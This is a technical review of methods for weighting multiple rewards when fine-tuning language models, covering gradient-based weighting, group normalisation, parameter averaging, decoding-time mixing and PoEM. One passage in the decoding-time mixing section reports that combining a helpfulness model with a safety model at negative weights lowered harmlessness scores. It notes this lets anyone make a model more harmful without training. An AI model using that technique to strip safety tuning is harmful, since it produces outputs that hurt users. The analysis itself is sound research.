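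The other method does change the weights. Let $\nabla J_i$ be the gradient of objective $i$ with respect to the model's parameters. At each step, the method computes

$$I_i = \Big\langle \nabla J_i,\; \sum_k \nabla J_k \Big\rangle, \qquad w_i \leftarrow \frac{w_i\, e^{\eta I_i/\mu}}{\sum_k w_k\, e^{\eta I_k/\mu}},$$

where $\eta$ is a learning rate and a larger $\mu$ makes the weights change more slowly. An objective gains weight if its gradient is large and points in a similar direction to the others. An objective that has stopped improving has a small gradient and tends to lose weight.

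Lu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics problems and compared this method with three fixed weightings. These gave accuracy a weight of 0.5, about 0.33 or 0.25, and split the rest equally between conciseness and clarity. The table gives the range across the three. Each figure is an average over the checkpoints in a run that no other checkpoint dominated.

| Algorithm | Weights | Accuracy | Response length in tokens | Clarity |
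|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | Fixed | 0.830–0.836 | 831–861 | 0.948–0.960 |
| GRPO | Gradient-based | 0.836 | 650 | 0.980 |
| REINFORCE | Fixed | 0.755–0.764 | 1,336–1,375 | 0.825–0.850 |
| REINFORCE | Gradient-based | 0.802 | 1,202 | 0.868 |
| RLOO | Fixed | 0.815–0.830 | 824–1,100 | 0.905–0.940 |
| RLOO | Gradient-based | 0.820 | 701 | 0.980 |

The changing weights gave shorter and clearer answers with all three algorithms, and accuracy improved noticeably with REINFORCE. The method also reached its best checkpoints about six steps sooner on average, out of roughly 70.

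Other methods combine the objectives' gradients directly. The classic example is the multiple-gradient descent algorithm (MGDA), which finds the shortest weighted average of the gradients. Unless that vector is zero, a small enough step along it improves every objective. If an easy objective's gradient is four times as long as a hard one's and perpendicular to it, MGDA gives the easy objective a weight of only 1/17, and both then improve at the same rate. Lu and colleagues' rule instead shifts weight towards the longer gradient.

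Gradient-Adaptive Policy Optimization (GAPO), which Li, Zhang and colleagues published in 2025, also works with the gradients. According to Lu and Jiang, it needs a separate backward pass for every objective, so it takes more computation than adding up rewards. They tested MGDA but not GAPO. On Qwen2.5-1.5B-Base, MGDA's accuracy fell by 0.42 from its peak, compared with 0.14 for the equal-weight sum. MGDA may do badly because it puts nearly all its weight on the objective with the shortest gradient, which is one that has stopped improving. Improving every objective at each step is also a different goal from reaching the trade-off that a developer chose.

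### Whether fixed weights got a fair trial

The baselines covered only three weightings, and the gradient-based method quickly moved outside their range. It lowered the weight on conciseness to about 0.2, while the baselines used 0.25 to 0.375. Lu and colleagues didn't retrain with the learned weights held fixed, so the improvement may come from better weights rather than from changing them during training.

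Other training settings also had a large effect. Each method had its own set of baselines. Both sets used the same three weightings, but the second set, for the gradient-based method, used a decaying learning rate and almost no clipping. With REINFORCE and a weight of 0.5 on accuracy, average length was 837 tokens in the first set and 1,375 in the second. With GRPO, one fixed weighting in the first set reached an accuracy of 0.837, a length of 650 tokens and a clarity of 0.970, which nearly matches the gradient-based method's result in the table.

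When Lu and Jiang later tested the gradient-based method on Qwen2.5-1.5B-Base, its final accuracy was 0.361, compared with 0.359 for equal fixed weights. On Qwen3-1.7B-Base, it avoided the interference that equal weights caused, so the benefit seems to depend on the model. Lu and colleagues also report limited gains on Ministral-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, where shorter answers consistently reduced accuracy.

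To show that fixed weights miss part of the front, researchers would need to train on a fine grid of weights, tune each run, and show that changing the weights during training reaches an outcome that no run on the grid, or mixture of such runs, can match. Neither study does this. Their results show only that equal weights are often a poor choice. Changing the weights still has a practical advantage if it finds a good trade-off in one run, since a grid requires many. But a developer who already knows the desired weights gains less from a method that replaces them.

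### What group normalisation does to the weights

Even with fixed weights, the training algorithm may change how much each reward counts. GRPO samples a group of responses to each prompt and gives each response an advantage, which determines how strongly training raises or lowers its probability:

$$A(x,y_j) = \frac{r_w(x,y_j) - \mu(x)}{\sigma(x)},$$

where $\mu(x)$ and $\sigma(x)$ are the mean and standard deviation of the combined reward within the group.

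Dividing by $\sigma(x)$ removes the scale of the rewards. If a group has two responses with combined rewards of 0 and 1, their advantages are −1 and 1. Rewards of 0 and 2 give the same advantages, even if the better response satisfied two criteria instead of one. The ratio of the weights stays the same within a prompt, but prompts with small reward differences count as much as prompts with large ones. Multiplying all the weights by 3 also doesn't change the advantages, so the total weight no longer controls how strong the reward is relative to the KL penalty.

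*GDPO* (2026) proposes standardising each reward separately within the group and then adding the results. A final normalisation over the whole batch keeps the advantages from growing as developers add rewards. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) calls the problem that GDPO addresses "reward collapse", in which different combinations of rewards end up with the same advantage.

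The table shows four responses to one prompt, with equal weights on correctness and format. The last column uses a later method, SA-MRPO, which the next subsection explains. The GDPO and SA-MRPO values are from before the final normalisation, which doesn't change their signs or order here.

| Response | Correctness | Format | GRPO | GDPO | SA-MRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1 | 1 | 1.73 | 1.58 | 0.64 |
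| Q | 1 | 0 | −0.58 | −0.73 | 0.07 |
| R | 0 | 1 | −0.58 | −0.42 | −0.36 |
| S | 0 | 1 | −0.58 | −0.42 | −0.36 |

GRPO gives the same advantage to Q, a correct answer in the wrong format, and R, a wrong answer in the right format. Whether this is a flaw depends on what the developer meant by the weights. Equal weights imply that the two responses are equally good, so the tie is consistent with the weighted sum. GDPO gives R the higher advantage because it divides each reward by its standard deviation. Only Q fails on format, so format has the smaller standard deviation and Q's failure counts for more.

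GDPO in effect replaces each weight $w_i$ with $w_i/\sigma_i(x)$. This helps when two reward models use very different scales, since a reward that ranges from 0 to 10 would otherwise dominate one that ranges from 0 to 1. But it also changes the intended trade-off from prompt to prompt. For a pass-or-fail reward in a large group, the multiplier is 2 when half the responses pass and about 10 when 99% pass. An objective that the model nearly always meets therefore gives no signal when every response passes, but gets a large weight when one fails.

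On a tool-calling task, *GDPO* reports better results than GRPO on both format and correctness, with correctness improving throughout training. Keeping more distinctions between responses can therefore help in practice. This is evidence that GDPO improves the rewards, but the comparison does not test whether the final model makes the trade-off that the original weights specified.

### Reducing the weight of mastered objectives

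Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered*, keep GDPO's separate normalisation but reduce the weight of a reward as it approaches its maximum. Their method, SA-MRPO, measures saturation $s_i$, which is 0 if the batch's average reward is at its lower limit and 1 if it is at its upper limit. The new weight is

$$\tilde w_i = w_i\,(1 - s_i)^\gamma.$$

With $\gamma = 0$ the weights stay the same, and a larger $\gamma$ shifts more weight to objectives with room to improve. In the example, treating the four responses as the whole batch gives a saturation of 0.5 for correctness and 0.75 for format. With $\gamma = 1$, their weights are multiplied by 0.5 and 0.25, which moves Q above R. Q passes R at a $\gamma$ of about 0.21, and Q's advantage turns positive at about 0.79.

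On mathematics problems, SA-MRPO was more accurate than GDPO in 12 of 15 comparisons. Its responses exceeded the length budget more often in 10 of the 15, though never more than 1.7% of the time. Each model came from a single training run. On programming problems, SA-MRPO passed more tests on three of four benchmarks, and its programs crashed as often as GDPO's or slightly more often.

Another experiment trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B repeatedly with different random seeds, using rewards for correctness and for short responses. The comparison includes SAW, a 2026 method that weights objectives by how much their rewards vary. The reward columns in the table come from one set of problems, and the last two columns come from four mathematics benchmarks.

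| Method | Correctness reward | Length reward | Sum | Benchmark accuracy | Response length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.327 | 0.419 | 0.746 | 47.8% | 2,212 |
| GDPO | 0.448 | 0.997 | 1.445 | 42.6% | 487 |
| SAW | 0.510 | 0.927 | 1.437 | 47.4% | 855 |
| SA-MRPO ($\gamma = 0.75$) | 0.533 | 0.923 | 1.456 | 49.9% | 856 |

SA-MRPO had the highest benchmark accuracy, but its lead over SAW is about the size of the variation between seeds. The sums are even closer, ranging only from 1.426 to 1.463 across all nine trained settings except GRPO. A developer who wanted equal weights would therefore have little reason to prefer one of these settings over another. The methods mainly reach different points along the same trade-off, and SA-MRPO reaches one with higher correctness and longer answers.

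GDPO with a larger fixed weight on correctness might reach a similar point, but the comparison doesn't include that setup. GRPO's benchmark accuracy was much lower, at 33.2%. However, the GRPO run also had a format reward and a KL penalty, so the experiment doesn't show that normalisation caused the gap.

SA-MRPO also assumes that a reward below its maximum can still improve, but a noisy reward model may never give the maximum score. Wang, Chen and colleagues tested this by setting the length reward to zero for a fixed 30% of possible responses. Correctness fell by 2.1 percentage points for SA-MRPO with $\gamma = 0.75$ and by 5.9 points for GDPO. These were again single runs.

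### Negative weights in these methods

None of these experiments used a negative weight. COVER's weights are exponentials, so they are always positive. The gradient-based method multiplies positive starting weights by positive factors, and SA-MRPO requires weights of at least zero. The experiments discouraged long answers by giving a positive weight to a reward for short ones.

Flipping the reward's sign in this way is also safer than giving it a negative weight when a developer wants to penalise something with these methods. GDPO treats the two versions identically, because standardising $-r$ gives the negative of standardising $r$, but SA-MRPO does not. If verbosity has a negative weight, its saturation falls as answers get shorter, so the factor $(1 - s_i)^\gamma$ rises and the penalty is strongest when verbosity is already at its minimum. With a positively weighted brevity reward, the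 pressure fades as answers become short enough. COVER and the gradient-based method also need the flipped version, because they treat an increase in every reward as an improvement.

GRPO poses a separate problem for negative weights because it divides each group's scores by their standard deviation, which magnifies small differences. In the running example, the standard deviation under the reference policy is 0.75 for helpfulness and 0.49 for helpfulness minus verbosity. With large groups at the start of training, GRPO would multiply these scores by about 1.3 and 2.0 respectively. If two reward models agree so closely that their difference has a standard deviation of 0.05, the multiplier is 20, and much of what it magnifies may be error. A developer can avoid this by dividing by the same fixed number for all prompts, or by subtracting the mean without dividing.

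## Whether combining trained models matches training on the combined reward

Training on a weighted sum requires a new run for each set of weights. A developer who has already trained one model per reward could avoid these extra runs by combining the models. Parameter averaging combines the networks' parameters into one new network. Policy composition keeps the networks separate and multiplies their probabilities, each raised to the power of its weight.

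Composing models in the product form gives the exact optimum for the weighted sum if each model is exactly optimal for its own reward. Parameter averaging has no such formula, but it takes less compute to run.

### Averaging the parameters

Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarded soups*, start from one fine-tuned model and train a separate copy on each reward, which gives parameter vectors $\theta_1, \dots, \theta_d$. The combined model uses

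$$\theta_\lambda = \sum_i \lambda_i\, \theta_i,$$

with simplex coefficients $\lambda_i$. The developer tries several sets of coefficients on validation data and keeps the best. The result is a single network, so it costs no more to run than one of its ingredients.

A network's output is not linear in its parameters, so the average of two good models could easily be a bad one. The method relies on two working hypotheses. The first, called linear mode connectivity, is that the averaged model scores at least as high on each reward as the average of the trained models' scores. The second is that the averaged models cover the Pareto front. If they do, then for every weighted sum of the rewards with nonnegative weights that sum to one, some averaged model is optimal, although its averaging coefficients need not equal the reward weights.

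Rame and colleagues prove that both hypotheses hold approximately if each reward is a quadratic function of the parameters and the curvature matrices share their eigenvectors. A short calculation shows why this helps. Suppose reward $i$ peaks at $\theta_i$ and falls off as $\tfrac12 (\theta - \theta_i)^\top H_i\, (\theta - \theta_i)$. Setting the gradient of the weighted sum to zero gives

$$\theta_w = \Big(\sum_i w_i H_i\Big)^{-1} \sum_i w_i H_i\, \theta_i.$$

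If every $H_i$ is a multiple $h_i H$ of the same matrix, this is an average with one coefficient per model, proportional to $w_i h_i$. A reward with a sharper peak gets a larger coefficient than its weight suggests. If the matrices share only their eigenvectors, each eigenvector direction has its own best coefficients, and a single coefficient per model is a compromise between them.

For example, suppose a model has two parameters, and training on reward 1 gives (0, 0) while training on reward 2 gives (1, 1). Reward 1 has curvatures of 4 and 1 in the two directions, and reward 2 has curvatures of 1 and 4. With equal weights, the combined reward is highest at (0.2, 0.8), where each reward is 0.4 below its peak. The best average of the two models' parameters is (0.5, 0.5), where each reward is 0.625 below its peak. For either trained model alone, the rewards are a mean of 1.25 below their peaks,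 so averaging the parameters achieves about three quarters of the possible gain.

The quadratic approximation is reasonable only if the models stay close together. Their shared starting point helps keep them close, and Rame and colleagues note that connectivity fails for networks trained from scratch.

They tested the method on LLaMA-7B with two reward models for summaries and compared it with separate training runs on weighted sums. They measured the area between each front and an ideal point, so lower is better. On news articles, averaging scored 0.367 and training on the sums scored 0.340. On Reddit posts, the scores were 1.176 and 1.186. The fronts were nearly the same, but they show only raw rewards and ignore differences in KL divergence.

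### Negative coefficients extrapolate

Weighting model 1 by 2 and model 2 by −1 gives $\theta_1 + (\theta_1 - \theta_2)$. The new model lies on the opposite side of model 1 from model 2, at the same distance from model 1. Nonnegative coefficients that sum to 1 keep the result between the trained models, and both hypotheses concern only that region.

In the quadratic approximation, extrapolation is exact for reward weights of 2 and −1 if the two curvature matrices are equal. With the unequal curvatures above, the weighted sum has a curvature of $2 \times 4 - 1 = 7$ in the first direction and $2 \times 1 - 4 = -2$ in the second. Because the second curvature is negative, the weighted sum rises without limit in that direction and has no maximum. The real KL-regularised objective does have an optimum for these weights, so the quadratic approximation fails here.

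AuthorMix, the style-transfer method described earlier, uses signed coefficients successfully, but it learns them layer by layer and doesn't copy them from reward weights.

### A network that averaging cannot handle

*Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2024) proves that parameter averaging can miss the optimum even when every trained model is exactly optimal for its own reward. Its example for the KL penalty has three responses, a uniform reference policy and $\beta = 1$. Reward $i$ gives 1 to response $i$ and 0 to the others. The optimal policy for reward $i$ therefore has logits (the scores that a softmax turns into probabilities) of 1 for response $i$ and 0 for the others.

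The network computes each logit by multiplying two parameters, one from each of its two layers. Model $i$ sets both parameters for response $i$ to 1 and the rest to 0. Averaging the models' parameters with coefficients $\lambda_i$ scales both by $\lambda_i$, so the logit for response $i$ becomes $\lambda_i^2$. For reward weights of 0, 1/3 and 2/3, the optimal logits are $t$, $t + 1/3$ and $t + 2/3$ for some $t \ge 0$. To produce these logits, the coefficients would have to be their square roots, which add up to at least 1.39. Simplex coefficients add up to 1, so no weighted average of the models' parameters produces the optimal logits.

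With weights of 0.5, 0.5 and 0, the optimum puts the first two logits 0.5 above the third, but the best average puts them only 0.25 above. That average is the optimal policy for $\beta = 2$, so averaging has weakened the effect of training. Coefficients of about 0.71 each would correct this case.

Negative coefficients cause a different problem. For reward weights of 1 and −1 on the first two rewards, the optimal logits are 1, −1 and 0. Combining the trained models with coefficients 1 and −1 instead gives 1, 0 and 0, because the network replaces negative values with zero between its layers. Without that step, the two minus signs would cancel and response 2 would get a logit of 1, the same as response 1.

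The theorem shows only that some network behaves this way. If a network stored its logits directly as parameters, averaging the trained models' parameters would exactly match training on the combined reward with the KL penalty. Shi and colleagues point out that the same holds for models that differ only in a final linear layer.

They also show how much the result of averaging depends on the parameters themselves. An attention layer contains two matrices that affect the output only through their product, so flipping the sign of both leaves the model's output unchanged. When the researchers did this in the last two layers of one T5-large model, averaging it with another model gave noticeably worse results than before the flip. Models fine-tuned briefly from the same start are unlikely to differ by such a flip, which may be why averaging often works.

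### Mixing next-token probabilities

Shi and colleagues propose multi-objective decoding (MOD) as the alternative. At each step, every model reads the prompt and the text so far, and MOD picks the token with the highest weighted sum of log-probabilities,

$$\sum_i w_i \log \pi_i(\text{token} \mid \text{prompt, text so far}).$$

The models must share a tokenizer, but they can differ in size and architecture. The drawback is that all of them have to run for every token.

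The idea extends beyond the KL penalty. An f-divergence penalises departure from the reference through a convex function $f$ of the probability ratio:

$$D_f(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, f\!\left(\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right).$$

Choosing $f(t) = t \log t$ gives the KL divergence used so far. At the optimum for reward $i$, the derivative $f'$ of the probability ratio equals $r_i/\beta$ minus a constant for each prompt. The trained policy therefore determines its reward up to that constant, and the optimum for the weighted sum is

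$$\pi_w = \pi_{\text{ref}} \cdot (f')^{-1}\Big(\sum_i w_i\, f'\Big(\frac{\pi_i}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\Big) - c(x)\Big),$$

where $c(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to one. With the KL penalty, this is the product form. With the forward KL divergence, $f(t) = -\log t$, it averages reciprocals of the probability ratios instead of logarithms. The formula also covers the Jensen-Shannon divergence and the α-divergences.

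Total variation and chi-squared fail because under these penalties the optimal policy can give a response a probability of exactly zero. If a chi-squared penalty, $f(t) = (t-1)^2$, replaces the KL penalty in the running example, with $\beta = 0.5$, training on helpfulness gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.3, 0.7 and 0. Any score for C up to 0.25 would produce the same policy, so nobody can tell from the policy whether C was slightly worse than A or terrible. Shi and colleagues prove that, unless $f$ keeps probabilities above zero, any method that uses only the trained policies can fall arbitrarily far short of the best policy.

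The exact formula doesn't depend on the signs of the weights, but the token-level shortcut does. Shi and colleagues leave out $c(x)$ to avoid computing it. With the KL penalty, this changes nothing because the constant only rescales the probabilities. With the forward KL divergence, it reduces the token's score to $1/\sum_i (w_i/\pi_i)$. For weights of 2 and −1 and probabilities of 0.3 and 0.1, the score is −0.3, which cannot serve as a probability.

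#### Models that are only nearly optimal

Shi and colleagues also bound the error from imperfect training. If each trained policy's log-probabilities are within $L$ of the optimal ones, and the KL divergence from the reference policy to every policy is at most $C$, then the composed policy's KL divergence from the true optimum is at most $2e^C L$. Their proof replaces a weighted geometric mean with a weighted arithmetic mean, a step that requires simplex weights.

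The argument used earlier for reward errors gives a simpler bound. An error of $L$ in a log-probability is an error of $\beta L$ in the reward that the policy represents, so the divergence is at most

$$2L \sum_i |w_i|.$$

This bound holds for signed weights and needs no assumption about $C$. For simplex weights it equals $2L$, which is never worse than the original bound. For weights of 5 and −4 it is $18L$.

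#### Results, including negative weights

The experiments date from 2024 and mostly use 7-billion-parameter models. With rewards for helpfulness, harmlessness and humour, MOD had a higher weighted score than parameter averaging at seven of ten mixed weightings. At equal weights, MOD scored 0.44 and averaging scored 0.39. Averaging scored higher at the other three weightings, which all put 0.4 or more on helpfulness. Compared with training on the weighted sum, MOD did better on summaries but worse when balancing harmlessness against humour.

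Another test combined a 7-billion-parameter coding model with two 13-billion-parameter chat models. With 75% of the weight on the coding model, the combination beat that model on coding, two reasoning tests and toxicity. With equal weights, the combination's coding score dropped to 22%, lower than the score of any of the three original models.

Shi and colleagues also tested negative weights by combining a model trained for helpfulness with one trained for safety. A separate reward model for each quality scored the answers to 200 prompts.

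| Weights (helpfulness model, safety model) | 1, 0 | 2, −1 | 3, −2 | 4, −3 | 5, −4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness score | 7.28 | 7.45 | 8.59 | 8.68 | 7.49 |
| Harmlessness score | −8.26 | −11.96 | −13.47 | −13.78 | −14.88 |

Harmlessness fell at every step, as intended with a negative weight. The sample answers remained readable, though some phrasing was awkward at the largest weights. Parameter averaging still produced sentences at weights of 2 and −1, but from 3 and −2 onward it repeated a single word, as expected when extrapolating too far from the trained models.

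Nobody trained a model on these signed rewards for comparison, so the test doesn't show how close MOD came to the optimum. It does show a risk of combining models, since anyone who can run both can use the safety model to make the other one more harmful without any training.

### Why the best next token depends on what follows

The product form applies to complete responses, while MOD uses it one token at a time. The results generally differ, even when every model is exactly optimal. Kurennoy and colleagues give an example with two policies, equal weights and responses of two tokens.

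Both policies choose 0 as the first token with probability 3/8 and 1 with probability 5/8. After 0, both choose "+" and "−" with equal probability. After 1, the first policy chooses "+" with probability 0.9, and the second chooses "−" with probability 0.9.

| Response | Policy 1 | Policy 2 | Geometric mean | Sequence-level optimum | Token-level mixing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, + | 0.1875 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 | 0.25 | 0.1875 |
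| 0, − | 0.1875 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 | 0.25 | 0.1875 |
| 1, + | 0.5625 | 0.0625 | 0.1875 | 0.25 | 0.3125 |
| 1, − | 0.0625 | 0.5625 | 0.1875 | 0.25 | 0.3125 |

All four complete responses have the same geometric mean, so half of the responses from the sequence-level optimum start with 1. Under token-level mixing, 5/8 of responses start with 1, because the policies agree on the first token and the rule ignores their later disagreement. After a first token of 1, the geometric means of the second-token probabilities add up to only 0.6. Token-level mixing rescales this sum to 1, which removes the sign that this branch is a poor compromise between the policies.

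With negative weights, the error can be much larger and in the opposite direction. For weights of 2 and −1, token-level mixing again starts with 1 in 5/8 of cases. After 1, the product for "+" is $0.9^2/0.1 = 8.1$ and the product for "−" is about 0.01, so the sequence-level optimum starts with 1 in 93% of cases. Disagreement between the policies now makes a branch more probable, because these weights give the largest products to responses that are likely under policy 1 and unlikely under policy 2.

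### Correcting the samples by accepting or rejecting

The decoder can easily keep the discarded information by multiplying together the normalisers $z_t$ that it divides by at each token, which gives $\rho(y) = \prod_t z_t$ for the whole response. If $q$ is the distribution that token-level mixing produces, the sequence-level optimum is proportional to $q(y)\,\rho(y)$. In the example with equal weights, $\rho$ is 1 for responses that start with 0 and 0.6 for those that start with 1.

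Kurennoy and colleagues analyse a known correction based on this identity, the independence Metropolis-Hastings method:

1. Generate $M$ responses independently by token-level mixing, and record $\rho$ for each.
2. Take the first response as the current one.
3. Go through the others in order. Replace the current response $y$ with the next one, $y'$, with probability $\min(1, \rho(y')/\rho(y))$.
4. Return the response that is current at the end.

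Importance resampling uses the same candidates but picks one at random, with probabilities proportional to $\rho$. The target chance of starting with 1 is 0.5. With two candidates, Metropolis-Hastings lowers the actual chance from 0.625 to 0.531, and importance resampling lowers it to 0.566.

The paper's main theorem is that, for any number of candidates and under every f-divergence, the Metropolis-Hastings output is at least as close to the target as the importance resampling output. The proof runs both methods on the same candidates and pairs their choices so that the Metropolis-Hastings choice almost never has the smaller $\rho$.

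#### How many candidates a long response needs

Neither method can return a response that token-level mixing didn't propose. Suppose a response consists of $N$ independent copies of the two-token example. The KL divergence of the target from the token-level distribution is then $0.032N$. Kurennoy and colleagues prove that the number of candidates must grow roughly like the exponential of this divergence, which is about 25 for 100 copies and about $10^{14}$ for 1,000. For long responses, even the best possible selection rule with that many candidates would produce a distribution whose total variation distance from the target is about one half.

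With weights of 2 and −1, the divergence grows by 0.25 per copy instead of 0.032, so a response of 100 copies would need about $10^{11}$ candidates.

Real policies may disagree less often than the ones in this example. Kurennoy and colleagues combined two versions of Gemma-4-E2B-it, one trained for accuracy and one for brevity, and tested the combination on 1,319 school mathematics problems. The lower bound on token-level mixing's average KL divergence from the target ranged from 0.74 to 1.64, depending on the weights. With three candidates, the correction raised accuracy by 0.8 to 1.2 percentage points and shortened answers by 11 to 26 tokens. Importance resampling did almost as well. With 17 candidates, a majority vote was more accurate than the correction, but its answers were longer.

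On conversations with rewards for helpfulness and harmlessness, the correction raised harmlessness but lowered helpfulness, and the weighted score fell at two of the three weightings. This is consistent with the theory, which guarantees a better KL-regularised objective but not a higher raw reward.

#### Which steps need non-negative weights

Kurennoy and colleagues assume simplex weights throughout, but several of their results hold more widely.

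| Step | With negative weights |
|---|---|
| The target is proportional to $q\rho$ | Still holds if all policies allow the same tokens |
| Metropolis-Hastings is at least as close as importance resampling | Still holds, because the theorem covers any positive $q$ and $\rho$ |
| Number of candidates grows with the divergence | Still holds, but the divergence can be much larger |
| Each $z_t$ is at most 1 | Fails, because the proof uses Hölder's inequality, which needs non-negative exponents |
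| $-\log \rho$ measures disagreement between the policies | Fails, because a negative weight counts disagreement in the response's favour |

If the weights don't sum to one, the developer can treat the reference as one more policy, with an exponent of $1 - \sum_i w_i$.

With simplex weights, $\rho$ never exceeds 1, which limits how far the target can favour any single response over $q$. With a negative weight, the bound on $z_t$ fails and $\rho$ has no such limit. If a policy in the denominator underestimates some token, a response containing that token gets an enormous $\rho$. Once the method accepts such a response, it will reject almost every response proposed after it. An accurate correction would thus reproduce the error magnification described earlier for division by a trained policy, whereas token-level mixing partly hides it by rescaling at every step.

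### Predicting a training run from existing models

Actual training may not reach the sequence-level optimum, which is a theoretical target. *PoEM* (Hamidieh, Daras and Torralba, 2026) directly compares composed models with models trained on the combined reward. It also accepts a new reward with unknown weights and estimates those weights.

The estimate uses a calibration set of prompts with several responses each. Let $\phi_k(x,y)$ be the log-ratio of trained policy $k$. For each prompt, PoEM subtracts the average over that prompt's responses from the new reward and from every log-ratio, which removes the arbitrary constants. It then fits weights $\alpha_k$ by ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty on large weights:

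$$\min_\alpha \; \sum_{x,y} \Big( \tilde r(x,y) - \beta \sum_k \alpha_k\, \tilde\phi_k(x,y) \Big)^2 + \lambda \sum_k \alpha_k^2.$$

Fitting to log-ratios avoids the assumption that each model is optimal for its reward, because any policy is exactly optimal for the reward $\beta\phi_k$ that its own log-ratio represents. If the fitted combination is within $\varepsilon$ of the new reward on every response, up to a constant for each prompt, then composing the models over complete responses gives a KL-regularised objective at most $2\varepsilon$ below the optimum. About 100 prompts with four responses each were enough for stable weights.

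A coverage score measures how well the fit works on held-out prompts. It is the share of the new reward's variation between responses to the same prompt that the combination explains. A low score means the existing models may not be able to imitate training on the new reward. But the score is an average, so it can miss a rare response that exploits the reward.

#### Adjusting the strength

Composed models often stayed closer to the reference than trained ones. GRPO and DPO both discard the scale of the reward, GRPO by normalising it and DPO by using only which response won. A model trained on an average of four rewards therefore moves about as far from the reference as a model trained on one. When Hamidieh and colleagues instead averaged the log-ratios of four models, the changes partly cancelled.

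They correct for this by multiplying the combined log-ratio by

$$\gamma = \left( \frac{\sum_k |\alpha_k|\, G_{kk}}{\sum_{j,k} \alpha_j \alpha_k\, G_{jk}} \right)^{1/2},$$

where $G_{jk}$ measures the overlap between log-ratios $j$ and $k$ and the absolute weights sum to one. For identical models $\gamma$ is 1. For four uncorrelated models with equal weights and log-ratios of equal size, it is 2. When the weights sum to one, the reference has an exponent of $1 - \gamma$, so a $\gamma$ of 2 means dividing by the reference policy once.

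#### Results on combined rewards

The models were small, mostly versions of Qwen3-0.6B. Two sets of models, one trained with GRPO and one with DPO, covered 20 rewards that a program can compute, such as readability and vocabulary diversity. Other sets used learned reward models and PPO.

In the table, the reward error is 0 if the composed model gains exactly as much reward as the trained one, and 1 if it is as far off as the reference model. The relative KL is the composed model's divergence from the trained model divided by the reference model's, so a value below 1 means the composed model is closer to the trained model than the reference model is. The reward errors use fitted weights, while the last two columns use the true weights.

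| Trained models | Combined rewards tested | Median reward error | Median relative KL | Closer than the reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 programmed rewards, GRPO | 32 | 0.28 | 0.24 | 32 of 32 |
| 20 programmed rewards, DPO | 32 | 0.19 | 1.05 | 13 of 32 |
| 4 general reward models, PPO | 8 | 0.05 | 0.29 | 8 of 8 |
| Helpfulness and harmlessness, PPO | 3 | 0.07 | 0.58 | 3 of 3 |

Combining trained models therefore came close to training on the combined reward for GRPO and PPO, which learn from responses the model generates as it trains. For DPO, which learned from a fixed set of responses, combining models matched the reward but usually not the behaviour, so a developer who checked only the reward would have missed the difference.

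On mathematics problems with rewards for correctness and length, the composed models were within 1.3 percentage points in accuracy and 15 tokens in length of the models trained on the combined reward. The best single model differed from those trained models by as much as 10 percentage points or 88 tokens.

Composition showed a limit in a test on tool calls, where the reward was correctness plus $w$ times a bonus for short reasoning. The weights were therefore 1 and $w$, and the reference had an exponent of $-w$. At the two largest values of $w$, 2.263 and 4, composition without the strength adjustment produced shorter reasoning than the trained models. With the adjustment, composition came closer to the trained models but recovered less of the reward as $w$ grew.

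Hamidieh and colleagues also estimated what a perfect sequence-level correction would do for three of the GRPO combinations, at two strengths each. The combined reward barely changed, and in all six cases the sequence-level product was further from the trained model than token-level mixing was. Getting closer to the theoretical optimum can therefore move the result away from what training produces, which may be what a developer wants to preview.

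#### Rewards that none of the models trained on

In a harder test, the researchers removed one model from a set and predicted it from the rest. For the programmed rewards, "covered" means a coverage score above 0.3. Every score in the third set was below 0.3, so they split that set at its median, using a variant of the score.

| Set | Covered | Median share of reward gain | Median relative KL | Closer than the reference |
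|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | Yes | 0.55 | 0.47 | 9 of 9 |
| GRPO | No | 0.22 | 1.04 | 5 of 11 |
| DPO | Yes | 0.69 | 1.28 | 3 of 9 |
| DPO | No | 0.29 | 2.01 | 0 of 11 |
| 10 varied reward models, PPO | Yes | 0.60 | 0.64 | 4 of 5 |
| 10 varied reward models, PPO | No | 0.43 | 0.99 | 3 of 5 |

Hamidieh and colleagues count a prediction as a failure if it recovers less than half the reward gain and is no closer to the trained model than the reference model is. Three of the 23 covered predictions failed, all with DPO, compared with 15 of the 27 uncovered ones. The coverage score is useful for deciding which predictions to ignore, but the failure criterion is lenient, and covered predictions typically recovered only a little over half the gain. The coverage threshold also doesn't transfer between sets of reward models. For the four general reward models, coverage was near zero, yet the predictions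 recovered 56% to 83% of the gain.

The most successful prediction was for training on an 8-billion-parameter reward model. Combining models trained on five smaller reward models from the same family matched the reward gain from that training, and the combined model was closer to the trained model than a second training run with the same reward was. This was only one target, and the smaller reward models had learned from the same preference data. When the researchers combined nine models trained on reward models from other groups, they got 60% of the gain, less than the 70% they got by picking the best of 16 samples from the reference model.

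Low coverage reflects a missing direction, and increasing the strength did not fix it. Even when the researchers tuned $\gamma$ using the trained model, recovery was much lower for uncovered programmed rewards than for covered ones.

### Negative weights in the regression

PoEM's regression formula allows negative weights, but the language-model experiments discouraged or excluded them. For combined programmed rewards, Hamidieh and colleagues added a penalty on negative weights, made the weights sum to one, and dropped weights below 0.01 before generating text. They also used non-negative least squares, which rules out negative weights. In a side experiment with image models, they used ordinary least squares, which can produce negative weights. They don't report the size or effect of any negative weight.

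The restriction would matter for the earlier example of a reward for help without extra length, which needs weights of 1 and −1. A non-negative fit on samples from the reference policy sets both weights to zero, as in that example's logistic regression, so the preview would be the reference policy itself.

Caution is still warranted because regression can give large weights of opposite sign to nearly identical log-ratios, just as it can to nearly identical reward models. Suppose two log-ratios each have a variance of 1, their correlation is 0.99, and their true weights are both 0.5. The calibration set has 100 responses, and the part of the reward that the models can't explain also has a variance of 1. The standard error is then about 0.1 for the sum of the weights and about 1.4 for their difference. If the estimated sum is correct but the difference is off by two standard errors, the estimated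 weights are 1.91 and −0.91, although both true weights are positive.

These weights would predict the calibration data almost as well as the true ones because the two log-ratios nearly cancel there. They could do much worse on responses where the two models differ more.

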